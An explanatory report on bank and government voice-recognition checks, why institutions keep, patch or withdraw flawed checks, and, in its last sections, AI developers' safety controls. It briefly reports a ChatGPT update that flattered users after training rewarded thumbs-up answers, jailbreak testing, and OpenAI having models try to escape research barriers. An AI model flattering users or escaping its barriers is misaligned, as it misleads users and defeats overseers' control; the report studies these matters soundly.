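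American firms made similar promises. In 2023, Senator Sherrod Brown wrote to Charles Schwab and Wells Fargo about cloned voices. Three years later, the *Schwab voice ID Service* still invited customers to say "At Schwab, my voice is my password", with a 2014 video promising no more PINs or personal questions. Riskier transactions may still require a PIN, according to a note. Wells Fargo's *Voice Verification* also relies on a preset phrase. Vanguard lists voice verification among its security tools but also requires security codes.

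Fidelity checks a customer's voice during ordinary conversation instead of asking for a set phrase, and assures customers that a voiceprint "cannot be duplicated or used elsewhere". This may be true of the encrypted numbers in Fidelity's database. But encryption doesn't stop an attacker with a voice clone, who imitates the customer's voice and doesn't need the stored voiceprint. Fidelity also tells customers who sound a lot like a relative that their voiceprint is uniquely theirs, although the BBC reporter's brother had got past HSBC's check nine years earlier.

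These web pages are good evidence that the services existed and of what customers were told about them, but not of the technology behind them, because a bank could have installed an excellent detector and left the old marketing text in place. TIAA, an American pension provider that introduced voice recognition in 2016, told PLANADVISER, for *Businesses Want Cybersecurity to Protect Voice Recordings, per Survey*, that it had kept developing its system to stay ahead of cloned voices and had trained staff monitoring calls. Lloyds had said in 2023 that it was deploying countermeasures. Some institutions have therefore probably patched their checks, but outsiders can't tell which ones, or how well the patches work.

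The Australian Taxation Office was still enrolling callers in voice checks in January 2026, according to its *Privacy notice* (2026). Anyone who declines has to answer a series of questions on every call. Services Australia still used voiceprints in place of both PINs and security questions, according to the Australian Government Architecture, a public catalogue of government systems. New Zealand's tax office, Inland Revenue, goes further by requiring voice ID for some self-service options, according to its *Verifying your identity*. People who distrust the check have to give up those services or use another channel.

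Some institutions were adopting voice recognition for the first time. Metro Credit Union, which has nearly 200,000 members in Massachusetts, chose a voice product in 2025 to shorten call-centre waits. Piedmont Advantage Credit Union announced in *PACU to Implement Voice ID Authentication Soon!* that it would launch its system in early 2026, citing faster verification as one reason. Centrelink and the Australian tax office had adopted voice recognition for much the same reason more than ten years earlier.

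### The accent complaint

In early 2026 the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between British customers and their banks, rejected a complaint about first direct, a brand of HSBC. The customer, Mr N, had failed the bank's voice check, Voice ID. He believed that it worked poorly with regional accents and said he had never agreed to it. The ombudsman, Susan Webb, wrote in her decision, *DRN-5929733*, that Voice ID makes banking more secure because it "cannot be guessed or imitated like a password or PIN".

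People had imitated customers' voices successfully, with and without software, and one of them had done it at HSBC, although nobody can guess a voice by trying numbers. Mr N's complaint had nothing to do with clones, so Webb had no particular reason to investigate them. Her decision links to first direct's own description of the service. She relied on the bank's explanation about accents, which she found credible but could not show to Mr N. She also ruled against him because the line was poor, the problem seemed to have happened only once, and he had refused to answer the questions that an employee asked instead.

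The sentence could matter more if a bank refused to refund money stolen with a cloned voice. The customer would probably take the dispute to the same service. The law puts the burden of proof on the bank, but an ombudsman who believed that voices can't be imitated might treat a voice match as strong evidence that the customer had called.

In a later decision about Halifax, *DRN 6253088*, the ombudsman left the design of security systems mainly to the bank's "commercial judgment" and accepted that the bank could decline to discuss them. Complaining to the ombudsman will therefore not tell customers what share of clones the check accepts, which is the number they would need. Still, an ombudsman can hardly redesign a bank's phone line over one complaint, and secrecy can be useful against fraudsters.

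### Two Swiss companies

Institutions that have stopped using voice recognition are hard to find. The clearest example is Swisscom, the Swiss telecoms company, which unexpectedly stopped in April 2019, well before cloning became cheap. At the time, campaigners were collecting nominations for a prize that shames organisations over their use of personal data. Big Brother Awards Schweiz's *Big Brother Award in der Kategorie Publikum* (2019) reports that eight nominations, a fifth of the total, were about voice recognition, and most of those named Swisscom.

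The prize went to PostFinance, the bank owned by the Swiss post office. PostFinance kept its system. In May 2025 the Swiss data protection commissioner ordered it to get customers' express consent before creating voiceprints and to delete any it lacked consent for (FDPIC, 2025). PostFinance appealed, but also planned to ask callers for a spoken "yes" from 2026. It said customers liked explaining their problem within seconds instead of answering several questions. The commissioner examined whether PostFinance was allowed to collect the voiceprints, so the bank could comply fully with the order even if its check accepted cloned voices.

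### Amazon, Google and Nuance leave

Some large suppliers did leave the market. Amazon launched its voice check for call centres in 2021, stopped accepting new customers on May 20, 2025, and ended the service exactly a year later. Google removed its Speaker ID product from its website in July 2025. Ping Identity's *Verify Voice Phrases (deprecated)* lists November 25, 2026 as the removal date for a smaller rival product.

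Microsoft's departure was less definite. Mitchell (2025) reports in *AWS & Google Have Left the Voice Biometrics Market, Microsoft Is Retreating* that Nuance had 80 to 90% of the market when Microsoft bought it in 2022. The original team then left and relationships with major clients faded. Matt Smallman, a voice security consultant, told Mitchell that Nuance's product, Gatekeeper, had not "officially" been on sale since July 2024, though companies were still buying and using it.

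Sources disagree about when support for Gatekeeper ended. Resemble AI's *The Gen AI First Alternative to Nuance Gatekeeper*, an advertisement for a rival product, gives December 2025 for the hosted version and June 2026 for the version customers run on their own machines. Mitchell wrote in August 2025 that Microsoft had set no end date. CX Today's *Nuance to Stop Supporting On-Premise Contact Centers* reported the same dates as the advertisement, from an August 2024 notice, but it mainly discusses speech-to-text and text-to-speech products. Genesys, which resold those products, also gives June 30, 2026 for them in its *Product End of Life Announcement* (2024). Resemble AI may therefore have applied the dates to the wrong product. Microsoft does not appear to have published a notice that gives an end date for Gatekeeper.

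People in the industry mostly give business reasons for the suppliers' departure, rather than defeat by voice cloning. Voice checks were a niche product even for Microsoft, partly because many companies worried about the cost and about privacy law. Installing them well takes a lot of specialist help, which doesn't suit firms that sell standard software to thousands of customers. In Biometric Update's *Amazon to end support for voice biometrics, recommends Pindrop* (2025), Simon Marchand, another consultant, blamed Amazon's exit on its lack of expertise and investment.

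Smallman thought cloning did play some part. As synthetic speech became harder to detect, he believed, the risk to Amazon's and Google's reputations grew, which made it easier for them to leave. A company that earns little from a product has a good reason to drop it before it is linked to a bank theft. Smallman also said that the two companies' products lacked the watchlists and synthetic-speech detection that top banks need. AWS's *Use real-time caller authentication with Voice ID in Connect Customer*, the manual for Amazon's service, describes both features, so he may have meant that they were not good enough. According to the manual, the service checked for fake speech only if the call centre had turned on fraud detection, so a call centre that used it only to authenticate callers got no warning about clones.

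Specialист vendors kept selling voice checks after Amazon stopped, which suggests that cloning alone had not made them unsellable. Amazon referred its customers to Pindrop, which had recently passed $100 million in revenue, though some of that came from detecting deepfakes. Call centres could transfer their callers' enrolment data to Pindrop, so Amazon's exit did not force them to give up voice recognition. Another specialist, Auraya, had announced in *Major Industry Shift* (2024) that large organisations were moving to its voice product because a "once-dominant" provider was reaching the end of its life.

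The departures still matter for security because detectors need frequent retraining. If a supplier loses interest in a product, a bank that keeps using it may soon have a detector trained on old voice clones. Smallman said Microsoft was still making small improvements to Gatekeeper, but its future plans were unclear. He was 95% sure the product would look very different or be gone within five years.

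### Microsoft comes back

A year after Mitchell's article, Microsoft announced a new voice check for its call-centre software. In *Dynamics 365 Contact Center* (2026), a notice dated August 12, it promised voice recognition from September 15. A second notice, dated August 13, described a public preview from August 31.

The new check avoids some of the business problems Mitchell described. Gatekeeper was separate from Microsoft's main products and needed specialists to install it, whereas the new check is part of the call-centre software and has ready-made call scripts the buyer can adapt. Voice clones had improved since 2024, so Microsoft's return is hard to explain if cloning drove it away.

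Microsoft says the feature will reduce fraud and staffing costs. It can identify callers before they reach an employee and also works when they talk to an AI agent. Buyers can choose to add security questions or a one-time password sent by text message. The notices do not include an attack success rate.

Extra checks make voice recognition safer, but buyers have a reason to leave them off because they can use up much of the time it saves. By the Australian tax office's figures, a voice check saved about 40 seconds a call. If sending a code and waiting for the caller to read it out took 25 seconds, the saving would fall to 15 seconds. A buyer might then reasonably ask why it should pay for voice recognition at all when the code provides most of the security.

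### The €95 million phone call

The largest thefts with cloned voices have not involved voice checks. In February 2026 Paolo Molesini, then chairman of the Italian private bank Fideuram, received a WhatsApp message that seemed to come from Carlo Messina, chief executive of its parent company, Intesa Sanpaolo. The message asked for urgent help with a transaction abroad. A caller who sounded like a senior partner at a prominent law firm then confirmed the request. Molesini told his finance department to make a series of transfers, mainly to accounts in China and Hong Kong.

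The thieves had cloned the lawyer's voice and took €95 million, according to two people cited in *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (Reuters, September 25, 2026). Fideuram noticed irregularities quickly, and authorities in three countries helped recover about €53 million. Some €36 million was still missing, which leaves about €6 million of the total unexplained. Both banks declined to comment.

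No software compared the lawyer's voice with a voiceprint. The thieves had to convince one man, and an earlier message had led him to expect such a call. Removing every voice check from Fideuram's phone lines would not have stopped them, but calling the lawyer back on a known number, or asking Messina in person, probably would have. A Swiss businessman lost millions in a similar way after two weeks of calls, as Biometric Update's *Deepfake voice fraud dupes Swiss businessman into transferring millions* reported in January 2026.

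Such cases don't test voiceprints, though reports often treat them as proof that voiceprints have failed. PYMNTS illustrated Altman's warning with the case of a finance worker in Hong Kong who sent $25 million to thieves after a video call with fake colleagues, but that worker was not using a voice check either. The case is good evidence that people can't recognise a clone, but it doesn't show how often software accepts one.

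Mitchell considered scam calls to vulnerable people the biggest danger from synthetic speech, and argued that they threaten passwords far more than voice checks. A frightened customer can give a PIN to someone pretending to work for the bank, but can't read out a voiceprint. This is a fair argument for voice recognition, but it is weaker than it used to be because a thief who keeps the customer talking for a few minutes can record enough speech to clone their voice.

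## What separated the checks that were kept, patched and withdrawn

Lloyds was still offering its voice check 45 months after a reporter fooled it, while the US Social Security Administration ended its three-day hold on telephone claims after 33 days. The table compares these and other cases. Two of the others come from *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022), a study of cancelled government systems. One is Australia's robodebt, which sent out thousands of incorrect demands to repay benefits. The other is the Dutch fraud screen SyRI, which a court found in 2020 to violate human rights.

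| Check | Who exposed the fault | Who bore most of the loss | Fallback | Required by law | Response | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSBC voice check | Reporter and his twin | Bank | Security questions | No | Patched | Months |
| Lloyds voice check | Reporter | Bank | Security questions | No | Retained | In use 45 months later |
| Halifax and Santander voice checks | Reporter | Banks | Older security details | No | Retained | In use 20 months later |
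| Centrelink voice check | Reporter | Taxpayers and clients | PIN and questions | No | Retained | In use in 2026 |
| Michigan fraud findings | Claimants and federal officials | Claimants | Staff review | No | Patched | 2 years from launch |
| Robodebt | Claimants and campaigners | Claimants | Staff checks | No | Withdrawn | Nearly 4 years from launch |
| SyRI | Campaigners | People flagged | Ordinary investigation | No | Withdrawn | 6 years from launch |
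| California benefit suspensions | Legislature's budget office | Claimants | Verifying before suspending | No | Patched | Unclear |
| Amsterdam welfare screen | City's own pilot | Applicants | Caseworkers | No | Withdrawn | About a year from live test |
| Social Security telephone hold | Agency's managers | Claimants | Ordinary processing | No | Patched | 33 days from launch |
| British benefit advances model | Department's analysis, obtained by a charity | Applicants | Appointments for everyone | No | Retained | In use over 2 years later |
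| ID.me at state benefit agencies | Claimants, then Congress | Claimants | Video calls | No | Mostly retained | No general end |
| ID.me at the US tax service | Campaigners and Congress | Taxpayers | Filing without an account | No | Patched | Weeks |
| Thai and Vietnamese bank face scans | Security company | Unclear | None in the app | Yes | Retained in Thailand, patched in Vietnam | 25 months in Vietnam |
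| Discord age check | Users | Children | Identity document | Yes | Patch announced | About half a year |

The times run from different starting points, so only large differences mean much.

Only three of the table's 15 rows end in withdrawal, and all three are fraud screens that had harmed honest people or threatened to. No institution in the table withdrew a check because the check accepted fakes. Swisscom gave up voice recognition, but it did so before voice cloning became cheap. Someone who is falsely accused may find a lawyer, while a successful fake may go unnoticed, and if the customer does complain, the bank can refund the money and keep the check.

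### Sixty-one cancellations

Redden and colleagues, at the Data Justice Lab in Britain, looked for automated systems that governments in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled. They found 61 by asking experts for examples and searching news reports and official documents, mostly in 2020. They wrote detailed case studies of 12 of these, based on documents and 23 interviews. They then counted the factors behind each decision.

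| Factor | Systems | Share of the 61 |
|---|---|---|
| Government doubts about effectiveness | 31 | 51% |
| Criticism or protest by civil society | 26 | 43% |
| Critical media investigation | 24 | 39% |
| Legal action | 19 | 31% |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 | 21% |
| Critical government review | 12 | 20% |
| Political intervention | 8 | 13% |
| Procurement or ownership | 6 | 10% |
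| Other | 5 | 8% |
| Company stopped offering the system | 3 | 5% |

The average system has 2.4 factors, so the shares add up to more than 100%. "Legal action" includes nine city bans on face recognition or predictive policing as well as ten legal challenges, eight of which succeeded.

Many of these cases differ from the ones in the first table because 18 were bans or moratoriums that the researchers classed as pre-emptive, and 12 others ended during development or after a pilot. Only 31 systems were already in use. Government reviews or legal challenges ended 18 of those, and critical media coverage played a part in 17. Redden and colleagues also define cancellation differently. They count Michigan's system as cancelled because the state stopped using it for automatic fraud findings. This report counts it as patched because the agency kept much of the software and added human review.

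A larger problem is that the sample includes only cancelled systems. Reporters had criticised 39% of them, but to tell whether bad press predicts cancellation, we would need to know what share of the surviving systems had also been criticised. Bad press would be a strong sign of cancellation if that share were 5%, but would have no predictive value if it were also 39%.

*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) avoided this by including failures. It examined 40 systems that critics wanted to abolish, of which 24 had been abandoned and 16 were still in use. The researchers drew on earlier research, three incident databases and conversations with experts, choosing cases that covered different fields and had enough public documentation. They stopped adding cases when new ones no longer revealed new themes. This is a reasonable way to find out which kinds of factors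 matter, but it can't show how much each one matters, and the paper does not count how often each reason led to abandonment.

Owners chose to end most of the abandoned systems, though few publicly explained why. When a court or regulator had to force the owner to stop, it took much longer, often several years, as with Robodebt and SyRI. In Idaho, lawyers for people whose care the state had cut worked 2,000 hours and spent more than $40,000 on experts to get a settlement.

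Johnson and colleagues also found that consumer products were abandoned faster than systems that organisations used on people who might not know about them. Bank voice checks fit this pattern poorly, because customers have to enrol, so they know about the checks, and they can leave. But a customer whose calls go smoothly has no reason to protest that the check would also accept a cloned voice.

Newer studies cover far more incidents in less detail. Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, searched a public repository of 2,109 incidents and controversies for words such as "suspension" and "withdrawal". After removing false matches and systems that had only been updated or had later returned, they had 91 abandoned systems, or about 4% of the entries. Of these, 77 had already been in use. Many entries do not record what eventually happened to the system, so the 4% is not a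 withdrawal rate. They also surveyed practitioners, because projects dropped before launch rarely make the news.

*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to label the responses reported in thousands of news articles about AI incidents. Only 288 of about 24,000 labels, or 1.2%, were for denial or avoidance. This probably understates how often organisations resist criticism, because the study used one article per incident and did not count a company as denying a problem if it disputed the details while also taking corrective action. Lloyds told a reporter in 2023 that it was deploying countermeasures, so its reply might not have counted as denial.

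Withdrawing a system may not undo the harm. In most of the cases that Johnson and colleagues studied, the owner never reconsidered the system's past decisions. *AI Debris* (2026) adds that a withdrawn system's outputs can stay in an organisation's records and influence later decisions, and that staff may keep using its categories and thresholds informally. An agency has therefore not fully withdrawn a fraud screen if it switches the screen off but keeps the flags in its files.

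### Named and unnamed companies

One study comes closer to an experiment on public exposure. In 2017 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial software that guesses whether a face is a man's or a woman's. Their audit, Gender Shades, found that the software made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. They sent the results to Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company behind Face++ that December, and published them with the companies' names in February 2018.

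*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos, two companies that the first audit had not named. The gap in the table is the difference between the highest and lowest group error rates.

| Company | Named in first audit | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Gap, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
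| Face++ | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 points |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 points |

All three named companies released new versions within about seven months, while the unnamed companies in 2018 were roughly where the named ones had been a year earlier. This is consistent with being named having made the difference. Kairos, one of the unnamed companies, still had a large gap even though it had engaged publicly with the first audit.

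The missing 2017 figures are a serious weakness, because Amazon and Kairos may have improved just as much from a worse start. There were also only two companies in that comparison group, and the companies to be named were not chosen at random. The named companies could have tuned their software to this kind of test without improving it elsewhere. Raji and Buolamwini note that IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women on its own copy of the test, whereas they measured 16.97%. IBM had counted only the answers its software gave with more than 99% confidence.

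Even so, it probably helped that the audit, unlike the reporters' calls to banks, measured error rates for three competitors on the same photographs. A company could see that it was behind and later show that it had caught up. A reporter who gets into one account with one cloned voice produces no error rate that the bank could try to lower or that its rivals could claim to beat. Nobody appears to have published a comparable test of several banks' voice checks.

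The named companies could also reduce the errors with better training data. The protests for racial equality were the immediate reason IBM left the face recognition market in June 2020 and Microsoft and Amazon restricted sales to the police.

### Ninety days to fix a flaw

Researchers who find a flaw in software often give its maker a deadline to fix it, but there is no such custom for verification checks. Google Project Zero (2019), a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, allows 90 days. If a fix reaches users in that time, the team publishes the details 30 days after the fix; otherwise it publishes them at the deadline. Before adopting deadlines, its researchers had let makers set the schedule for more than a decade. Many fixes took over six months, and some never came.

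By July 2025 the team had reported 2,131 flaws under its 90-day deadline, and makers had fixed 95.5% of them by the deadline or within the 14-day grace period introduced in February 2015. Of the 1,927 flaws reported since the grace period was introduced, makers fixed 85% within 90 days and another 12% during the grace period, which suggests that they work to the deadline.

These are the team's own figures, with no comparison group, and fixes may have become faster everywhere as companies grew more professional. Google Project Zero also says that some makers put its reports ahead of those without a deadline, so part of the gain may come from slower fixes for other flaws. Makers also miss deadlines. In Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency 2025*, about a third of the fixes took longer than 90 days, and three took around 200.

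Evidence from before these deadlines is harder to interpret. Anderson and Moore cited research in which public disclosure led to faster fixes. Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) reanalysed data on flaws from 2001 to 2003. In the raw figures, makers took longer to fix public flaws, perhaps because researchers tended to report the most dangerous flaws privately and makers fixed those first. After adjusting for severity and other factors, the analysis concluded that privately reported flaws took 35% longer to fix than public ones.

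That conclusion looks backwards. The author used a Cox model to estimate how quickly flaws were fixed, so a positive coefficient means a faster fix. Private reporting has a positive coefficient on average. So does severity, as one would expect if makers fix dangerous flaws first. The model also fits the data poorly, so it is weak evidence for either side.

Faster disclosure may not protect users unless somebody installs the fix. *CVEs With a CVSS Score Greater Than or Equal to 9* (2026) found that the average time from registering a critical flaw to publishing it had fallen to about 33 days in 2024, but that fixes did not necessarily come sooner. It attributes this partly to the many interdependent parts in modern software. A bank that buys its voice check from a supplier has a similar problem, because it relies on the supplier for a better detector and then has to install it. Willis (2025)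 announced that Project Zero would begin naming the maker and product within a week of reporting a flaw, partly so that companies further down the supply chain would know a fix was needed.

An institution can also look for its own faults before anyone else does. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) studied large American firms that got early access to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that is good at finding software flaws. Compared with Chinese and Russian firms that had no access, they more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, and they fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by 0.9 percentage points from 1.4%. Mosk does not test whether publishing a flaw speeds up its repair, but the result suggests that a large increase in known faults need not overwhelm the people who fix them.

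The comparison with verification checks is imperfect, because a bank can't make a customer's voice hard to copy the way a programmer can fix a faulty line of code. A deadline could still force a bank to decide whether to keep, patch or withdraw a check. In the 21 months between the reporters' successful calls to Lloyds and Halifax, neither bank had to report what it had done.

### Four explanations against the table

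Liability explains only some of the responses. In the Michigan and robodebt cases, claimants bore the harm and the systems ran for years, as expected if institutions react only to failures they are liable for. But Social Security, Amsterdam and the American tax service all acted within about a year, two of them within weeks, although other people would have borne most of the harm.

The banks would be an even clearer failure for the liability explanation if impostors were costing them millions, because they refund most victims and yet kept their voice checks. But if Lloyds and Santander were right that they had seen no such fraud, they had nothing to refund, and liability gave them no reason to act. The refund figures that would settle this are not public.

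Thailand, Vietnam and Discord all kept the checks that the law required, even after people found ways around them. Legal compulsion can't explain the differences among the other 13 rows, where no law required the check and institutions variously kept, patched or withdrew it. In five of those rows, institutions mostly or entirely kept the check, so a bad check can survive without legal compulsion. Law can also end a check, as it did with SyRI.

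The difficulty of the fallback explains the public agencies' decisions better than liability does. Amsterdam's caseworkers were still doing their old job, Social Security only had to stop waiting, and American taxpayers could file without an online account. Britain would have needed an appointment for every applicant, and it kept its model. Johnson and colleagues likewise found that stand-alone products were easier to abandon than systems that other processes depended on. When courts ruled against algorithms that decided who got care, officials had to create a replacement process quickly.

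At first sight, the voice checks don't fit this explanation, because Lloyds, Halifax and Centrelink all had older checks ready and kept using voice. But switching to a fallback can still be expensive. By the earlier estimate, asking questions instead would have cost HSBC about £1.9 million a year in staff time, which a large bank could afford but would rather not pay.

Publicity from journalists or campaigners only partly predicts whether an institution will respond to a fault. HSBC changed its settings after the BBC's report, and the tax service retreated within weeks of an outcry. In another of Johnson and colleagues' cases, Oregon had used a child welfare algorithm for four years and decided to drop it two weeks after the Associated Press wrote about it. But Lloyds, Halifax, Santander and Centrelink kept their checks after reporters exposed them. Social Security's managers recommended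 ending the hold because of their own figures.

Exposure seems to work when the audience can penalize the institution for doing nothing. Taxpayers complained to members of Congress, who could make trouble for the tax service. A bank customer who hears a radio report about voice clones will probably do nothing, because the bank will refund any stolen money.

A combination of explanations fits the cases better than any single one. Institutions acted quickly when someone with power over them could see the harm and they had a tolerable way to work without the check, or at least without its worst part. But one can nearly always find a combination that fits a few cases after the fact. Four yes-or-no explanations allow 16 combinations, and the table has only 15 rows. The rows aren't independent either, since Lloyds and Halifax belong to one group and Nuance supplied several of the voice checks.

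The cases are also unrepresentative, because they include only those that a journalist, court, auditor or campaigner made public. A bank that tested its own voice check, found that it accepted cloned voices and quietly removed or patched it would not appear in the table. The table therefore probably makes institutions look more stubborn than they are.

### When it makes sense to keep a broken check

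A broken check can still be worth keeping if it stops ordinary fraud and the realistic alternative, counting its own mistakes, is worse. That may be true of both the banks' voice checks and the British advances model.

An institution that keeps a check for good reasons looks the same from outside as one that keeps it out of neglect, because both defend it. They differ in what they have measured. A bank with good reasons to keep voice recognition should have tested it with clones of consenting employees' voices. It should know what share of current clones the system accepts, and how that compares with the share of impostors who can answer its security questions. It should also know how much fraud follows calls approved by each method. A simple comparison of those figures could mislead, because customers who enrol in voice recognition may differ from those who don't.

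Random spot checks would be more reliable. The bank could ask 1% of callers who had passed the voice check to also approve the call in its app, and follow up every failure. At HSBC's 2019 volume of 8.75 million verifications, that would be 87,500 calls. If one accepted caller in 10,000 were an impostor, the bank would expect about nine in the sample. If it found none, it could be 95% confident that the true rate was below roughly one in 29,000. Some genuine customers would fail because they had lost their phone or forgotten how the app works, so staff would have to call them back on a known number. An impostor with the customer's unlocked phone would still get through.

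A benefit agency should recheck a random sample of flagged claims, and also investigate some claims that its screen passed to learn how much fraud the screen misses. It should compare the results with those of its alternative, such as random checks by staff.

Finally, the institution should decide in advance what result would make it stop using the check. Social Security came close to this when its deputy commissioner weighed the frauds found against the delays and recommended ending the hold. A bank could commit to suspending voice access if more than one in ten new voice clones gets past the whole system, and repeat the test every few months. Publishing the exact rate might help criminals choose a target, so the bank could instead give it to its regulator, with the date of the last test and the cloning programs used.

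## AI safety controls under commercial pressure, 2023 to 2026

Some AI developers decided in advance what would make them stop. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Someone who helped develop such policies recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the aim was for a company to declare it unsafe to train a model with certain abilities until certain protections were ready. The company would then hurry to build those protections because its next model depended on them. No bank is known to have made such a promise about its voice check.

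A safety promise is hardest to keep when a competitor is about to release something better. Anthropic loosened its safety policy in February 2026. Seven months later, OpenAI held back a model that did badly in safety tests. Someone who knew the history of voice checks and fraud screens might have expected Anthropic's decision, but probably not OpenAI's.

### Controls that work like checks

GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* sorts developers' safeguards into five practices. Developers shape the model itself in two of them, by filtering its training data and later training it to behave safely. The other three are monitoring, access control and evaluations before release. These three resemble verification because each leads to a judgement that can be a false positive or a false negative.

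| Safety control | What it judges | Wrong acceptance | Wrong rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter on requests and answers | A conversation | A criminal gets dangerous help | A nurse asking about overdoses gets a refusal |
| Age or identity check | A user | A child gets the adult version | An adult gets the teenage version |
| Test before release | A model | A dangerous model goes on sale | A safe model goes on sale late |

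A filter typically scores each message for danger and blocks it above a threshold. Dangerous requests are rare, so most blocked messages may be innocent, just as most transactions flagged by a fraud screen are. A developer can limit the effect of wrong flags by using a milder response than blocking. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes a model that can refuse a wider range of requests from users the company considers potentially high-risk. A researcher wrongly flagged this way may get more refusals but keeps the account.

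When a release test wrongly rejects an AI model, the developer loses sales, but the harm from a wrong acceptance may fall on people who never used the model. A fraud screen's wrong rejection instead leaves the claimant without money. Commercial pressure to loosen a release test is therefore stronger than the pressure to loosen a bank's voice check.

### ChatGPT guesses its users' ages

OpenAI announced age checks for ChatGPT after news stories and lawsuits alleged that chatbots had played a role in several teenagers' suicides. The company called the checks "a privacy compromise for adults" but a worthwhile one, according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification*. OpenAI announced the rollout on January 20, 2026.

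A program estimates whether a ChatGPT account belongs to someone under 18. It uses the user's stated age, the age of the account, the times of day the user is active and their usage patterns over time, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction*. If the program classifies the user as probably a minor, ChatGPT limits sensitive material. An adult placed in the teenage version can send a selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside verification company. Persona deletes the image within seven days and gives OpenAI only a date of birth or an age estimate, according to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*.

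ChatGPT's age detection wrongly restricted some adults. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* (2026) reported that some of them resented having to hand over more personal details to correct the mistake. YouTube had introduced a similar system the year before, which also wrongly restricted many adults, according to Android Authority's *ChatGPT is rolling out YouTube-style age prediction* (2026). These complaints show that errors happen, but not how often.

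Even a low error rate would affect millions of people. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in January 2026, according to a news report carried by LexisNexis. If 10% of them are under 18, and the program catches 90% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults, it would miss 8 million minors and wrongly flag 36 million adults.

| | Treated as a minor | Treated as an adult |
|---|---|---|
| 80 million minors | 72 million | 8 million |
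| 720 million adults | 36 million | 684 million |

At these invented rates, two thirds of flagged users would be minors. That is a much higher share of correct flags than in the fraud example, because minors are much more common among users than fraudsters are among claimants. But 36 million adults would have to prove their age, and 8 million minors would get the adult version. OpenAI will hear from many of those adults but hardly any of the minors.

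The selfie check also has to be accurate, because OpenAI stops predicting an account's age once the owner has verified it. A mistaken verification could therefore last, whereas a mistaken prediction may change when the program runs again. Persona also supplied the check on Reddit that reportedly accepted a video-game character in July 2025, though it may have improved its product since.

### Five predictions

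The history of voice checks, face scans and fraud screens suggests how AI developers might treat their safety controls. Each prediction below includes an observation that would count against it.

| Prediction | Earlier case behind it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Developers first adopt the controls that let them launch something | Agencies adopted voice checks to make self-service possible and calls shorter | A costly control that opens no product or market |
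| They measure controls on ordinary cases | Lloyds' trial with 50,000 genuine customers | Regular tests by people trying to defeat the control |
| A demonstration alone brings a patch or a statement | HSBC limited attempts, and Lloyds defended its check | A withdrawal after a demonstration that had cost the developer nothing |
| Withdrawal needs law, liability or cost | A court ended SyRI, and delays ended the Social Security hold | A withdrawal with none of the three |
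| A withdrawn control returns if the need persists | Microsoft's new voice check | A lasting need that nobody tries to meet again |

Most of the events below happened before these predictions were written, so a good fit between them is weaker evidence than a successful forecast would be.

Age prediction at first looks like a control OpenAI built so that it could launch an "adult mode" in ChatGPT, which it could hardly have offered without some way of telling adults from children. Sam Altman had spoken of allowing mature content for users who verified their age. In December 2025 Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications, said she expected adult mode in the first quarter of 2026.

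But in March 2026 OpenAI postponed adult mode indefinitely, while keeping the age checks. The Daily Perspective's *OpenAI shelves ChatGPT adult mode, pivoting away from consumer gambles* (2026), a second-hand account, lists several reasons: unacceptable error rates in the age checks, advisers' fears about mental health, objections from staff and investors, and a change of strategy. Lloyds and Halifax, by contrast, kept protecting accounts with a check that reporters had beaten. OpenAI was giving up a product it had not yet launched, which is easier than taking away a service that millions of people already use. It also faced lawsuits over harm to teenagers, so liability probably explains the age checks better than adult mode does.

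### The flattering update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and users found that it praised and agreed with them far too readily. The company began restoring the previous version three days after finishing the rollout. In a post that May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, it explained that the update had scored well in its standard tests and in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the release tests measured flattery, and OpenAI released the update.

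This closely fits the prediction about ordinary cases. Most people enjoy compliments, so a trial that asks users whether they like the new version is a poor way to detect flattery. Part of the training had also rewarded the model for answers that users gave a thumbs-up. A bank makes a similar mistake when it judges its voice check by how many customers get through without complaining.

The prediction is less accurate for other controls, because AI developers pay people to attack their models. OpenAI uses internal and outside testers to look for "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to do something it should refuse, and retests new models against known jailbreaks. It also has teams of its own models try to escape the barriers around its research systems. None of the banks that reporters fooled is known to have tested its voice check so aggressively. Like tests of cloned-speech detectors,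 these tests can't measure how well a control will work against a method nobody has thought of yet.

The reversal also seems to contradict the prediction that a demonstration brings only a patch or a statement. After users posted embarrassing examples, OpenAI withdrew the whole update within days, though no law required it to. It helped that the previous version still worked and was easy to restore. Strictly, OpenAI withdrew a model and patched the control, promising to treat problems of this kind as a reason to block future launches. The prediction therefore holds only in a narrower form, covering how developers treat their tests and filters but not their products, which can change much faster.

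### If a rival releases first

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 defines "High" and "Critical" levels of dangerous ability. The company does not release a model at the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and at the Critical level it also requires protections during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee provides oversight.

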